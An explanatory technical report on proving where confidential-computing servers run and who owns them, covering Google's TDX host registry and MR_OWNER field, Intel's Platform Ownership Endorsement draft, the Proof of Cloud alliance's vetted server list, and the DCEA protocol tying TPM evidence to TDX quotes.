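An inspector at the data centre could try a more direct test by disconnecting the server from all networks and then having relying parties send new nonces to whoever claims to be that server. If quotes with its PPID and the new nonces still arrived, somebody else would have the key. A lack of quotes would not rule out a copy of the key, because whoever held it might choose not to answer.

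## Google's public registry of its TDX host machines

Anyone who checks a TDX quote can read the server's PPID, but the quote does not show who owns the server or where it is. Google publishes part of this missing information in a registry of individual hosts that run its TDX virtual machines. Anyone who has a host's PPID can look up the host's region and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also puts a value in each quote that ties the quote to one customer's virtual machine.

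### Looking up a host

The auditor from the earlier example knows that a quote came from a genuine Intel platform, and now wants to know whether that platform belongs to Google. Google's tutorial uses a command-line tool called gceprovenance, which checks the host in four steps:

1. It checks the quote's signatures and nonce.
2. It reads the PPID from the PCK certificate.
3. It requests the record for that PPID from "confidential-host-registry", a public folder in Google's online storage service.
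4. If there is a record, it saves a copy and reports that it found one.

The auditor can't skip the first step, because anyone who rents a TDX machine from Google could copy its host's certificate into a forged quote, and the lookup would still succeed.

The sample record in the tutorial has only two fields:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| zone | us-central1 | The region or zone where the host is |
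| timestamp | 2026-02-17T11:25:12Z | When Google last provisioned and verified the host's attestation certificates |

The sample record gives the location only as us-central1, a Google region in Iowa. Google divides its regions into zones, and the tutorial creates its virtual machine in the zone us-central1-c. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists TDX machines in four zones of that region, and in 28 zones across 13 regions worldwide. If every record is like the sample, the location field can narrow a machine's location to one of 13 regions, but not to a building or rack.

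According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, a TDX host presents its platform manifest to a Google-run cache of Intel certificates, then stores its certificates on disk and shares them with its virtual machines. The timestamp presumably marks the last time the host completed this process. It does not show that anyone confirmed the host's location on that date.

### Tying a quote to one virtual machine

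Several customers can have virtual machines on the same host, so the PPID does not show whose machine produced a quote. Google uses another field for this, MR_OWNER, one of the 48-byte fields in the quote body. It contains a hash of three details:

- the number of the customer's project, which is Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources
- the zone
- the ID of the virtual machine, which Google calls an instance

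In the tutorial's sample output, the three values are project 123456789012, zone us-central1-c and instance 987654321098765. Google writes them as text in a fixed format and computes the SHA-384 hash, which is 48 bytes long. A verifier that knows the values can compute the same hash and compare it with MR_OWNER. Because the values include the zone, a match gives a more precise location than the sample host record does.

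Someone who does not know the values can't easily recover them from the hash, because numbers as long as those in the sample allow about 10^27 combinations for each zone. The hash still works as a pseudonym, because all quotes from one virtual machine contain the same value. Google does not support moving a running TDX virtual machine between hosts, but if the customer stops it and it restarts on another host, its quotes should contain a new PPID and the same MR_OWNER value.

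This check can expose a company that forwards the auditor's nonce to a different virtual machine. If the auditor knows which instance should answer, a quote from any other instance fails the comparison.

However, the auditor needs a reliable source for the three values. Google's tool gets them from the metadata server, a service that a virtual machine can query about itself. This suits customers checking their own machines, but an outside auditor cannot query that service from its own computer. If the auditor asks the company for the values instead, the company can supply the decoy's values.

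Google had an older way to identify an instance, described in *Mind the Gap*, an article by Flashbots, which runs TDX services for the Ethereum blockchain. Google signs a certificate for each machine's virtual TPM, a security chip that the host imitates in software, and this certificate contains the instance ID and project. With MR_OWNER, the information is in the TDX quote itself, so the verifier does not have to connect the quote to a separate certificate.

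### Why the two checks depend on each other

The host's software sets MR_OWNER when it creates the trust domain, and the quote includes the value. Intel's hardware does not check what the value means, and Google's use of the field is its own convention. In deployments of dstack, the software that Phala documents for its confidential virtual machines, the field usually contains only zeros.

Someone with their own TDX server could therefore compute the hash for another person's Google instance and put it in MR_OWNER. The quote would have valid signatures and a matching hash. Only the host lookup would reveal that the server isn't Google's, because Google's registry should have no record for that server's PPID.

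| | Host record | MR_OWNER value |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A physical host | One virtual machine |
| Who assigns it | Google | The software on the host, which Google normally controls |
| Who can read it | Anyone who has the PPID | Anyone who has the quote, but only as a hash |
| How long it lasts | Google does not say | As long as the virtual machine keeps its project, zone and instance ID |
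| What a match proves | Google lists a host with this PPID | The host's software assigned these details to the virtual machine |
| Whose word it depends on | Google's | That of whoever controls the host |

Bare-metal servers could weaken the combination. Flashbots writes that Google also offers TDX on these servers, where a customer rents the whole machine and runs the host software. That customer could choose any MR_OWNER value. Google's tutorial does not mention whether the registry includes bare-metal servers, and the sample record has no field that would distinguish them.

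### What the auditor has to take on trust

Google supplies the location in each record. The processor does not measure where the server is, so every check would still succeed if Google entered the wrong region, by mistake or on purpose. Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025), which describes research in progress, had already discussed lists of PPIDs kept by cloud providers and identified the need to trust providers to give a correct list as the main challenge. It also discussed estimating a machine's location independently with protocols such as GoAT, which was developed to check where files are stored.

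A Google customer who worries about impostors can reasonably rely on Google to identify its own hosts, since TDX already requires customers to trust the operator not to attack the hardware physically. But an auditor who wants to check Google itself has only Google's word for which hosts it runs.

The record is also weak evidence to show someone else later. The sample contains no signature, although Google signs the reference values it publishes for its firmware. The auditor knows the record came from Google because it downloaded the file over an encrypted connection to Google's storage service, but a saved copy does not prove this to anyone else. The record's two fields also do not show which PPID it belongs to.

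Failing to find a record proves less than finding one, because the server may belong to another company or may be a Google host that Google has not added to the registry or has removed from it. The request may also have failed. The auditor does not learn where the server is in any of these cases.

Looking up a host's record also lets Google see that someone at the auditor's network address is interested in that host, because the request contains its PPID. An auditor can check a quote offline without Intel knowing, but has to contact Google to look up a new host in the registry.

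### Whether outsiders can list the hosts

Google documents how to look up one PPID, but not whether outsiders can list all the records. In its storage service, a folder's owner can let people read files whose names they know without letting them list the files. If Google has set up the registry this way, an outsider must already have a PPID to look up its record, and guessing one is not feasible.

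An old PCK certificate would be enough. The outsider could also rent TDX machines in each region, collect a quote from each and look up the hosts. The resulting list would be partial and would over-represent hosts with free capacity, and it would cost more as it grew.

If Google allows listing, anyone could count its recorded TDX hosts by region and see when each last received certificates, but not which customers use a host or what it runs.

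### When a host moves, resets or leaves Google

Google's tutorial does not explain what happens to a record in these cases. The way PPIDs work determines part of the answer:

- **Google moves a host to another region.** The PPID stays the same unless Google also resets the keys. Google has to update the location, or auditors will see the old one.
- **Google resets a host.** The new PPID needs a new record. If Google leaves the old record in place, someone who had copied the old key could still use that identity.
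- **Google sells or discards a host.** If nobody resets the server and Google leaves the record in place, the next owner's quotes will pass the host check. The next owner also controls the host software, so they can choose the MR_OWNER value.

Flashbots describes the same danger for Intel's proposed ownership statements. A stolen machine keeps its identity if nobody resets it, and a dishonest operator could hand over machines without resetting them. Flashbots calls such schemes a "snapshot" of the supply chain because they depend on the provider to keep its inventory up to date.

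The sample record has no expiry date or status, so an auditor who worries about old records would have to limit the timestamp's age. Google does not say how often it provisions certificates, so a short limit might reject hosts in normal use.

A verifier can also compare the start date in the PCK certificate with the timestamp in the record. If the certificate is newer, someone may have obtained it outside Google's process, for example after buying or stealing the server. Google's tutorial does not include this comparison, which works only if Google updates the record whenever a host receives a new certificate.

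### Launch date and coverage

The registry's launch date is unclear. Google Cloud's release notes for confidential virtual machines list changes up to 2 September 2026 but have no entry for the registry. *Confidential VM attestation*, the main page on the subject, does not mention it either. If the sample record comes from a real host, Google wrote that part of the tutorial after 17 February 2026.

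Google does not state that every TDX host has a record. Its documentation does show which types of machine could have one:

| Machine type | Processor | TDX support |
|---|---|---|
| C3 standard | 4th generation Xeon Scalable | Generally available since 27 September 2024 |
| A3 High with one Nvidia H100 GPU | 4th generation Xeon Scalable | Generally available since 31 July 2025 |
| C3 standard with local solid-state disks | 4th generation Xeon Scalable | Generally available since 2 September 2026 |
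| C4 standard | Xeon 6 | In preview since 31 July 2026 |

The tutorial uses a C3 standard machine. Google's other confidential virtual machines run on AMD processors, which have no PPID, so a registry based on PPIDs cannot cover them. Google also does not let customers attach TPUs, its own AI chips, to confidential virtual machines. The registry therefore covers at most part of Google's servers.

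### Who uses the registry

Like Google's own tool, Flashbots' software library for checking attestations includes the host lookup. The library's users can now find out whether a Flashbots service runs in a Google data centre or, as Flashbots puts it, "potentially someone's basement."

In one Flashbots service, traders upload secret trading programs to a TDX virtual machine that Flashbots operates. A trader whose income depends on such a program needs to know that neither Flashbots nor a competitor can read it. Anyone who stole keys through physical access to the server would defeat TDX's protection, and ordinary attestation does not show whether the server is in a guarded data centre or in the operator's office.

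The lookup makes this attack harder. Without it, an attacker can use the key of any suitable server. If the trader accepts only PPIDs in Google's registry, the attacker needs the key of a listed host, which for an outsider normally means getting physical access to a machine in one of Google's data centres.

Flashbots adopted the registry because it is available now and needs only one web request, but considers it specific to Google. A verifier working with several cloud companies would need a separate method for each, and many companies have no such registry. Flashbots wrote in 2025 that all providers should ideally use the same protocol for PPIDs. It would now prefer Intel's format for signed ownership statements, which any hosting company could adopt.

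## Intel's format for signed statements of who owns a platform

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a small signed file that names the owner of one platform. Flashbots would prefer this format to Google's registry. Any hosting company can issue POEs, and a relying party with a copy can compare it with a quote without contacting the company. Intel has published a white paper about the idea, two software tools, and a draft specification by Bronk and colleagues, dated 23 July 2026.

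### The question a quote leaves open

According to Bronk and colleagues, relying parties often need to know whether the cloud company that claims to host their workload actually operates the attested platform. A quote contains the PPID and usually the PIID, but neither reveals the operator's name. Asking the server does not help, because whoever controls it can choose the answer. A statement of who operates the platform has to come from an outside party that the relying party already trusts.

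Intel's main concern is physical attacks like those that exposed signing keys in 2025. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes POE as a way to "establish who physically controls the hardware" that runs sensitive workloads. This overstates what POE does, because the processor cannot detect who controls it. The relying party receives an issuer's signed statement of who the owner is, which nobody can alter without invalidating the signature.

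### What an endorsement contains

The file uses CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), a format for data that verifiers compare with attestation evidence. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is still working on CoRIM. Intel's version has four main parts:

| Part | Contents | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The PIID of one platform | 16 or 32 bytes |
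| Claim | The owner's name | 1 to 1,024 bytes of text, preferably a DNS name |
| Validity window | Start and end dates | Both required, with no maximum length |
| Signature | An ECDSA signature and the signer's certificates | The signer may leave out only the root certificate |

The condition and the claim form a rule that if a quote contains this PIID, the platform belongs to this owner. Each file can hold only one such rule, so a company with 10,000 servers has to issue 10,000 files. It can replace the file for one server without changing the others.

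Bronk and colleagues prefer DNS names because they are globally unique and human-readable. An owner without a suitable DNS name can use another globally unique name, such as a company identification number. The draft does not require anyone to check that the owner controls the domain, whereas a certificate authority would check this for a website. The verifier must pass the name on unchanged and leave the relying party to interpret it.

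### The draft's example

The draft includes a complete sample file for an imaginary cloud company:

| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | csp.example |
| Owner | csp.example |
| PIID | Abbreviated |
| Valid from | 2 June 2026, midnight UTC |
| Valid until | 2 June 2031, midnight UTC |
| Where to get a newer endorsement | A web address that includes the PIID |

The signer's certificates have their own expiry dates, and the verifier accepts the file only while both the endorsement and all the certificates in it are valid. Suppose that csp.example's signing certificate expires on 2 June 2028. Checks at different times would then give these results:

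| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027: the quote contains the PIID in the file | The owner is csp.example |
| 1 March 2027: the quote contains another PIID | The file does not apply |
| 1 July 2028: the company has not renewed its certificate | The verifier rejects the file |
| 1 July 2028: the company has added a new certificate for the same key | The owner is csp.example |
| 1 March 2029: the company has renewed its certificate but sold the server without resetting it | The owner is csp.example, which is wrong |
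| 3 June 2031: the company has renewed its certificate | The verifier rejects the file |

The certificates are outside the signed part of the file, so the company can add a new one without signing the endorsement again. The fifth case is the most serious because every check succeeds even though the answer is false.

### Who signs an endorsement

Platform owners, cloud companies or managers of server fleets sign endorsements, rather than Intel. A relying party therefore checks two chains of trust. Intel's chain shows that the PIID belongs to a genuine platform, and the issuer's chain shows who vouches for the owner's name.

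The issuer and the owner can differ so that a cloud company or a provisioning service can sign on the owner's behalf. For example, a bank with its own servers could have a specialist company prepare them and issue the endorsements, which would name the bank as owner and the specialist as issuer. A relying party that accepts only endorsements signed by the owner has to enforce that rule itself, and the draft recommends that verifiers report both names so that it can.

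Besides comparing the names, the relying party must check that the certificate chain leads to a root it trusts for statements of ownership. Someone with a server at home could create a certificate with the name csp.example and use it to sign a file that names csp.example as the owner. The file would have the right format, matching names and a valid signature, so the relying party could reject it only by checking the root.

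An honest issuer also needs to know that a PIID belongs to one of its own servers. Flashbots summarises how Intel's white paper proposes to check this. The cloud company first records the permanent registration ID (PRID) of each processor it buys. Intel signs a Platform Composition Manifest, which ties a server's PIID to the PRIDs of its processors. The company can compare these PRIDs with its records before it signs the endorsement. If maintenance gives the server a new PIID, the company can repeat the comparison and issue a new endorsement.

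This comparison should stop a company from endorsing a machine that somebody has slipped into its fleet, if its inventory is correct. But an endorsement in the draft's format contains neither the PRIDs nor the composition manifest, so the relying party cannot tell whether the issuer made the comparison.

POE also cannot cover every SGX server, because Xeon E servers have no PIID to include in an endorsement. All TDX servers should have a PIID.

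### How a verifier matches the PIID

The verifier needs a quote and an endorsement, which can arrive separately. The draft's rules amount to this procedure:

1. Check the quote in the usual way and read the PIID from its PCK certificate.
2. Check that the endorsement uses the POE format and contains exactly one rule.
3. Verify the issuer's signature and certificate chain.
4. Check that the date is within the validity window and the lifetimes of the certificates.
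5. Compare the PIID in the endorsement with the one in the quote, byte for byte.
6. If they match, report the owner's name, preferably with the issuer's.

As with Google's registry, a verifier that skipped the first step could accept a forged quote with a copied certificate.

A verifier must ignore most fields it does not recognise, so that it can read files from later minor versions of the format. It must reject a file with a different major version.

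The fifth step depends on the length of the PIID. The draft allows 16 or 32 bytes, although revision 1.4 of Intel's certificate specification allows only 16. PIIDs of different lengths do not match, even if one is a padded copy of the other. Bronk and colleagues cite the later revision 1.5 and do not explain why they allow 32 bytes. *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2026), a companion draft with broader scope, defines the PIID as a string of bytes with no fixed length. The longer form is most likely meant to leave room for future platforms, perhaps those that produce quotes without SGX.

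The draft also labels the PIID with a numeric code that it describes as matching the one in Intel's certificates, but Revision 1.4 lists a different code. A verifier can't find the PIID in a certificate of that format by searching for the draft's code, so its developer has to specify where the field is.

### Tools, adoption and status

Intel provides two open-source tools. The POE Generator extracts PIIDs and creates signed endorsements, and the POE Evaluator compares an endorsement with a quote and reports the owner. The first release of the generator, which Benny_Intel announced on Intel's forum, only extracts the PIIDs and writes them to a structured file that other programs can read. Intel plans to distribute the generator with future versions of its DCAP software, which should make it easier for data centres to install.

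There is little sign of adoption so far. The draft's list of implementations contains only Intel's two tools, and the draft mentions Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services only as examples of what an owner's name could look like. Flashbots expects POE to become the usual way to verify that a server belongs to a cloud company, but knew of no timetable for deployment. It notes that the design does not depend on features unique to Intel, so other processor makers could adopt it. They would need an identifier that works like the PIID.

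The specification is a work in progress. The July version, numbered 01, is the second and expires on 24 January 2027 unless the authors replace it. All three authors work at Intel. They submitted it as individuals for publication as an informational document, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

*Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) describes endorsements of any kind and is much further along than Intel's format. The IETF has approved the draft for publication, but that approval does not extend to Intel's format. Cloud companies could still use POE without waiting for the IETF, because Intel assigns all the new codes the format needs.

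### Limits and the draft's remedies

Bronk and colleagues discuss several weaknesses and suggest what issuers and relying parties can do about them:

| Limit | Remedy in the draft |
|---|---|
| No common authority vouches for issuers | The relying party decides separately which issuers to trust |
| The issuer may not be the owner | The relying party compares the two identities and applies its own rule |
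| Nobody can revoke a single endorsement | Issuers use short validity windows, or revoke a signing certificate |
| Intel's generator sets a lifetime of five years by default | Issuers choose a shorter one and renew endorsements, for example at each TCB recovery |
| An old endorsement can outlast a change of owner | The new owner gets a new endorsement, and the operator does a factory reset |
| The PIID lets observers track a platform | Issuers consider who receives endorsements, and a factory reset creates a new PIID |

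Deciding which issuers to trust is the hardest of these problems to solve at scale. A customer of one cloud company can get that company's root certificate when signing the contract. But a service that accepts servers from 50 hosting companies has to obtain 50 root certificates and decide which servers each company may vouch for. POE gives these companies a common file format, but it has no equivalent of a web browser's list of trusted authorities.

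#### Lifetime and revocation

Five years is a long default validity period for a statement that nobody can withdraw individually. If someone stole the server in the draft's example in June 2027 and did not reset it, the endorsement could still name csp.example as the owner for four more years.

Renewing the endorsement at each TCB recovery would shorten this period. Recoveries 20 and 21 began six months apart, which is about a tenth of the default lifetime. Intel does not start recoveries at fixed intervals, so an issuer would have to allow some extra time to avoid gaps.

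The design does not require issuers to renew so often, because the PIID does not change when the operator installs security updates. Flashbots says this is deliberate, so that cloud companies can patch their servers without issuing new endorsements. But this also makes it easy to leave an old endorsement in use.

Revoking the signing certificate works sooner, but it affects every endorsement signed with it. If one certificate covers 10,000 servers, revoking it over one stolen server means issuing 9,999 new endorsements. The draft suggests separate intermediate authorities for different fleets, customers or batches. With 100 servers in each batch, the company would have to replace only 99 endorsements. Flashbots mentions that a cloud company could request revocation when it retires a machine, but the draft defines no way to revoke a single endorsement.

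A company could also use short-lived signing certificates, although the draft does not present them as a remedy for missing servers. It could give each batch of servers a certificate that is valid for three months and keep renewing it. If a server went missing, the company could stop renewing that batch's certificate and sign new endorsements for the remaining servers with another key. The missing server's endorsement would then fail within three months, even if a verifier never checked a revocation list.

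#### What a factory reset leaves behind

After a factory reset the server has a new PIID, so the old endorsement no longer matches its quotes. Bronk and colleagues call this orphaning the endorsement. It is a good way to prepare a server for sale, because it works even if relying parties are told nothing about the old endorsement.

The old endorsement still has a valid signature, though. It would match quotes signed with a PCK that someone copied before the reset, or quotes from the server if someone restored its old platform keys from a backup. So a seller should destroy any backup as well as reset the server.

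#### Ownership, location and host software

An endorsement gives the owner's name but has no field for an address or a data centre. Flashbots writes that a match shows the cloud company has endorsed the hardware as running in one of its data centres, but the relying party has to assume that the company keeps all its endorsed servers in them. The endorsement remains valid if the company lends a server to a partner or moves it to another country.

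Another proposal, *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025), deals with location directly. Richardson points out that a device may be unable to detect where it is in a cabinet or which electrical circuit supplies it, so human auditors might have to inspect the device and endorse these facts. The draft expired in October 2025. An auditor's statement would be stronger evidence of location than an owner's name, but only for the time of the inspection.

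The endorsement does not cover the software on the host either. Flashbots gives the example of a compromised insider who runs a modified hypervisor on a properly endorsed server. A hostile hypervisor may be able to infer secrets from how the trust domain uses the processor, even without reading the trust domain's memory.

### What an endorsement reveals about its owner

The PIID in a quote already lets recipients recognise a platform instance, and an endorsement adds the owner's name. Bronk and colleagues warn that everyone who receives the endorsement can see the link between the two, and advise issuers to consider whether that is acceptable before giving one to parties they do not trust.

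One endorsement may reveal very little about a large cloud company, since its customers already know whose servers they rent. A large collection is more sensitive. Each endorsement represents one platform instance, so someone who gathered all of a company's current endorsements could estimate how many servers it had prepared for SGX or TDX. A company that discreetly hosts servers for others might object to even one endorsement that named its client.

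In the draft's example, the address for a newer endorsement contains the PIID, so a relying party that visits it reveals which platform it is interested in, as with a lookup in Google's registry. If the website answers everyone, anyone who has seen the server's PIID in a quote can also look up its owner. The issuer could avoid both problems by sending endorsements directly to its customers, or by having the server supply its endorsement with each quote.

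A factory reset limits tracking, but the server then needs a new endorsement. If the new one also names csp.example, an observer can tell that the same company owns both platform instances, but not whether they are the same server.

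## The Proof of Cloud list and the use of a second security chip to tie a quote to a data centre

Google's registry and Intel's ownership endorsements usually depend on a hosting company to identify its own servers. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of mainly blockchain and confidential computing projects, instead vets servers itself and lists the ones it approves. Researchers at Flashbots and two universities have proposed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence from a second security chip in the server. Both are responses to attacks in 2025 that used physical access to a server to recover Intel-certified signing keys.

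### Who runs the list

As a longer-term response to the 2025 attacks, Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes use SGX, proposed checking that its nodes run at known cloud companies. In the meantime, it proposed letting any server in Microsoft's Azure cloud join automatically and requiring a vote for others. A shared list of vetted servers could also help smaller hosting companies, which have no registry like Google's.

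iExec's *Proof of Cloud* names 11 members, including iExec itself: Secret Network, Phala, Automata, Primus, Nillion, zkP2P, Oasis, Flashbots, zkVerify and Aleph Cloud are the others. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Proof of Cloud Website*, a description of the code behind its site, lists only Secret Network and Phala, so it is probably older. Projects apply to join through an online form.

### How the alliance vets a server

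The alliance plans three levels of checks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes how far it has got:

| Level | Method | Status in the article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human witnesses confirm that a particular hosting company controls the server | In use |
| 2 | A second security chip provides evidence, as in DCEA | Not deployed |
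| 3 | Continuous monitoring | Not deployed |

Members held the first vetting ceremony at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference, according to zkVerify (2025). They vetted five servers at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. The participants, who included Phala's co-founders and Secret Network's chief executive, sent random challenges to the servers and checked the TDX quotes that came back. They compared hashes of their results and exchanged files for a later audit.

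These steps show that a server with a particular PPID is running, but not which building it is in. Evidence of its location must come from a visit or from the hosting company. zkVerify mentions facility visits and audits among the alliance's methods, and iExec describes inspections of data centres with biometric locks and armed guards. Neither makes clear whether anyone was beside the five servers during the ceremony.

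Several members then sign an entry that links the server's hardware ID to the facility. zkVerify says that no member can approve or change an entry alone.

A two-socket server can keep its PPID when a technician replaces a processor, so a listed server could contain a processor that no witness has seen. A factory reset gives the server a new PPID, which the alliance has to add to the list. The Ritual employee argues in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that vetting processors one by one does not scale.

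The alliance does not appear to have published the size of its list. The only available figure is from zkVerify, which counted five servers in December 2025, with a sixth due within weeks.

### How a verifier queries the list

The alliance publishes software that checks quotes against the list. Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* describes these steps:

1. The verifier sends a quote to a server that runs the software.
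2. The server checks the quote with Intel's verification library and reads the PPID. For an AMD processor, it uses another tool and AMD's chip ID.
3. The server looks for the ID on the list of approved machines and on a list of revoked ones. A machine on both lists counts as revoked.
4. The server answers yes or no, or returns a signed token if the verifier asked for one.

The token contains a hash of the quote, an ID and label for the machine, the time, and the main measurements. It is signed, so the verifier can show it to someone else as evidence of the check, unlike the unsigned record in Google's tutorial. The software also has a mode that apparently requires several parties to contribute to the signature. The recipient still has to check the measurements and the nonce.

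A smaller program from Proof of Cloud accepts a hardware ID without a quote and reports whether the alliance has verified that ID. As with Google's registry, the answer is useful only to someone who has already checked the quote.

Neither program's documented response has a field for the server's address or data centre. The verifier learns that the alliance has approved the machine, and has to rely on the label for anything more. The alliance's charter promises a public log of entries, but according to the Ritual employee, the log did not yet have an interface for queries. This conflicts with zkVerify's description of a registry that anyone can inspect.

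The software does not support Phala's claim that anyone can use the scheme to detect and revoke relocated hardware "immediately". Somebody has to notice the move and report it. The developers also build the revocation list into each version of the software, so a revocation takes effect on a checking server only when its operator installs a newer version.

As with Intel Trust Authority, whoever runs the checking server receives the whole quote. A verifier can avoid this by running the software itself.

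### What users object to

Some users object that a PPID does not show how the owner secures the machine. Someone could have tampered with a server before the alliance vetted it, or could do so later during maintenance. If they copied the server's keys and used them to sign quotes elsewhere, the list would not reveal it.

Users also complain that they cannot see how the alliance reached its decisions. A positive answer does not include who inspected the server, when, or what evidence the inspectors collected. Critics see a conflict of interest because members profit when customers trust the listed servers. Phala, for example, sells computing on servers that it presents as covered by the scheme, and its co-founders took part in the first ceremony.

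The alliance does not seem to have replied publicly to either objection. Its procedures partly address the second, since a member needs other members' signatures to list a server, but those members may have similar commercial interests. The alliance has also written a draft charter and a document on its level 1 methods, but users cannot learn from these general rules what evidence exists for a particular server.

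Its planned second level would address part of the first objection by giving verifiers fresh evidence about the server's host software with each check, so they would not depend only on a past inspection.

### Adding a second root of trust

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, October 2025, revised March 2026) presents DCEA, a protocol for tying a quote to a data centre. It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip, separate from the processor, that records measurements of the software a computer starts and signs them with its own keys. Despite the paper's title, DCEA does not use the alliance's list.

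Each TPM has an endorsement key, which identifies the chip, and can create attestation keys, which sign its quotes. In DCEA, the cloud company issues a certificate for the endorsement key to vouch that the TPM is in one of its data centres. The verifier checks Intel's certificate chain to confirm that a trust domain runs on a genuine processor, and the cloud company's chain to confirm that the TPM belongs to one of the company's servers. The protocol must also show that the processor and the TPM are in the same machine.

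Rezabek and colleagues consider two settings. In the first, the cloud company runs the host software and gives each virtual machine a virtual TPM. In the second, a customer installs its own host software on a bare-metal server, which has a physical TPM. The second is harder to secure because the customer may be the attacker.

### Which measurements must agree

The virtual TPM and TDX both record what the trust domain loads when it starts. A TPM stores these measurements in numbered platform configuration registers (PCRs), which correspond to fields in the TDX quote:

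| Virtual TPM registers | What they cover | Field in the TDX quote |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | Virtual firmware | Measurement of the trust domain's initial contents |
| PCRs 1 and 7 | Firmware data and settings | First runtime register |
| PCRs 2 to 5 | Operating system kernel and startup options | Second runtime register |
| PCRs 8 to 15 | Operating system applications | Third runtime register |

The values in the TDX registers and the TPM's PCRs may not match directly, partly because one TDX register can cover several PCRs. Software in the trust domain can compute comparable values from the TPM's event log, which lists the individual measurements.

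Two servers that run identical software produce identical measurements, so matching measurements do not identify a machine, although a mismatch shows that something is wrong. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the endorsement key's certificate to show which machine holds the TPM, and use the measurements as a consistency check.

AMD's current processors lack comparable runtime registers, so the protocol does not yet work on them. Arm's design has such registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commercially available hardware that supports it.

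### The protocol on a bare-metal server

On a bare-metal server, DCEA links the trust domain to the physical TPM in four steps:

1. **Measure the host.** When the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the program that provides the virtual TPM. It records the results in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. **Restrict the key.** The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those two registers contain the approved values.
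3. **Connect the two quotes.** The trust domain puts a hash of the key's public half in its TDX quote. The physical TPM also signs a digest of that public half.
4. **Check everything together.** The verifier sends a nonce and receives a TDX quote and a TPM quote. It checks both certificate chains, the nonce, the hash of the key and the measurements.

If the customer installs a modified hypervisor, registers 17 and 18 contain different values and the attestation key stops working. DCEA can therefore reveal a change in the host software, which an ownership endorsement cannot do. This helps only if the verifier knows which host software is acceptable. Rezabek and colleagues recommend publishing the source code of components such as the hypervisor and BIOS so that outsiders can check them.

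In the managed setting, the verifier compares the quotes in much the same way but has less hardware evidence. The cloud company controls both the virtual TPM and the certificates, so the result is reliable only if the company operates them honestly.

### What the protocol assumes of the operator

A verifier that uses DCEA has to trust the cloud company to do several things:

- refrain from physical attacks on its own servers and prevent other people from carrying them out
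- issue certificates only for genuine TPMs in its data centres
- erase sensitive keys when a server leaves the protected site

It also requires that nobody compromised the server before it arrived. On a bare-metal server, it does not require trust in whoever installed the host software.

The certificates are the biggest practical obstacle. TPM manufacturers also certify endorsement keys, but a manufacturer's certificate shows only that the chip is genuine, and the chip could be in anyone's home. Rezabek and colleagues say the main assumption behind adoption is that cloud companies will extend their certificate systems. Their security analysis is less strict, because it allows a certificate from either the manufacturer or the cloud company. A verifier that needs evidence of location should accept only the cloud company's certificate.

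Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue from a physical attack than it could gain. This is plausible if the company itself decides to steal. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual employee notes that a government could compel a cloud company to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer, in which case the company's concern for its reputation would not protect the customer.

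### Passing off a quote as another machine's

The main threat is a dishonest operator that runs a trust domain on a machine under its physical control and presents TPM evidence from a server in a real data centre. The TDX quote and the TPM quote could both have valid signatures even though they came from different machines.

In DCEA, the nonce rules out old quotes. The hash in the TDX quote ties that quote to one TPM attestation key, so the operator cannot substitute a TPM quote signed with another key. That key works only on a host with the approved software. If the two machines run different software, the measurements disagree. Flashbots also suggests limiting response times, because sending requests to a distant machine adds delay.

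Rezabek and colleagues support these arguments with a mathematical proof that the protocol is as secure as an idealised system that can attest to its own location, even if the host software is malicious. The proof uses universal composability, a framework for showing that a protocol stays secure when it runs alongside others. One step relies on a technique that is only a conjecture in the earlier work the proof builds on.

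The proof also assumes that nobody can forge signatures from genuine hardware, so it does not cover an attacker who has already copied an Intel-certified key. Such attacks are one of the paper's main motivations. A list of PPIDs would help, because a quote signed with a key from an unlisted server would contain an unlisted PPID.

Another weakness is that Intel's certificate does not identify the TPM in the same server. Two machines running the same approved software produce the same measurements, so the defence seems to depend on that software answering only requests from its own virtual machines. A cloud company could strengthen the link by certifying which TPM belongs with which PPID, but the protocol does not require this.

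If the TPM evidence turns out to be worthless, the verifier still has an ordinary TDX quote with its usual guarantees.

### The prototype and its measured overhead

Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Google Cloud because it was the only company they examined that fully supported both settings:

| Company | TDX virtual machines | Virtual TPM | Bare-metal TDX servers | Physical TPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
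| Google Cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IBM Cloud | Yes | Special offerings | No | No |
| OVH | Yes | No | Yes | Special offerings |
| Amazon Web Services | No | Yes | No | No |

Azure's entries make it look more suitable for DCEA than it is. Azure places an extra layer of software between the hypervisor and the customer's virtual machine, and the two sets of available measurements cover different components. Rezabek and colleagues conclude that a verifier cannot match the two sets as DCEA requires.

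They timed the parts of the protocol separately, with 500 runs of each:

| Operation | Managed virtual machine | Bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | 0.3 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| TDX quote | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparison of measurements | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Sum | 0.55 seconds | 1.85 seconds |

Both columns use the same average comparison time. Rezabek and colleagues give a total of roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits only the managed setting. The bare-metal total would fall to about 1.3 seconds if the server produced the two quotes at the same time. Either delay is acceptable if a customer checks the server once at the start of a session.

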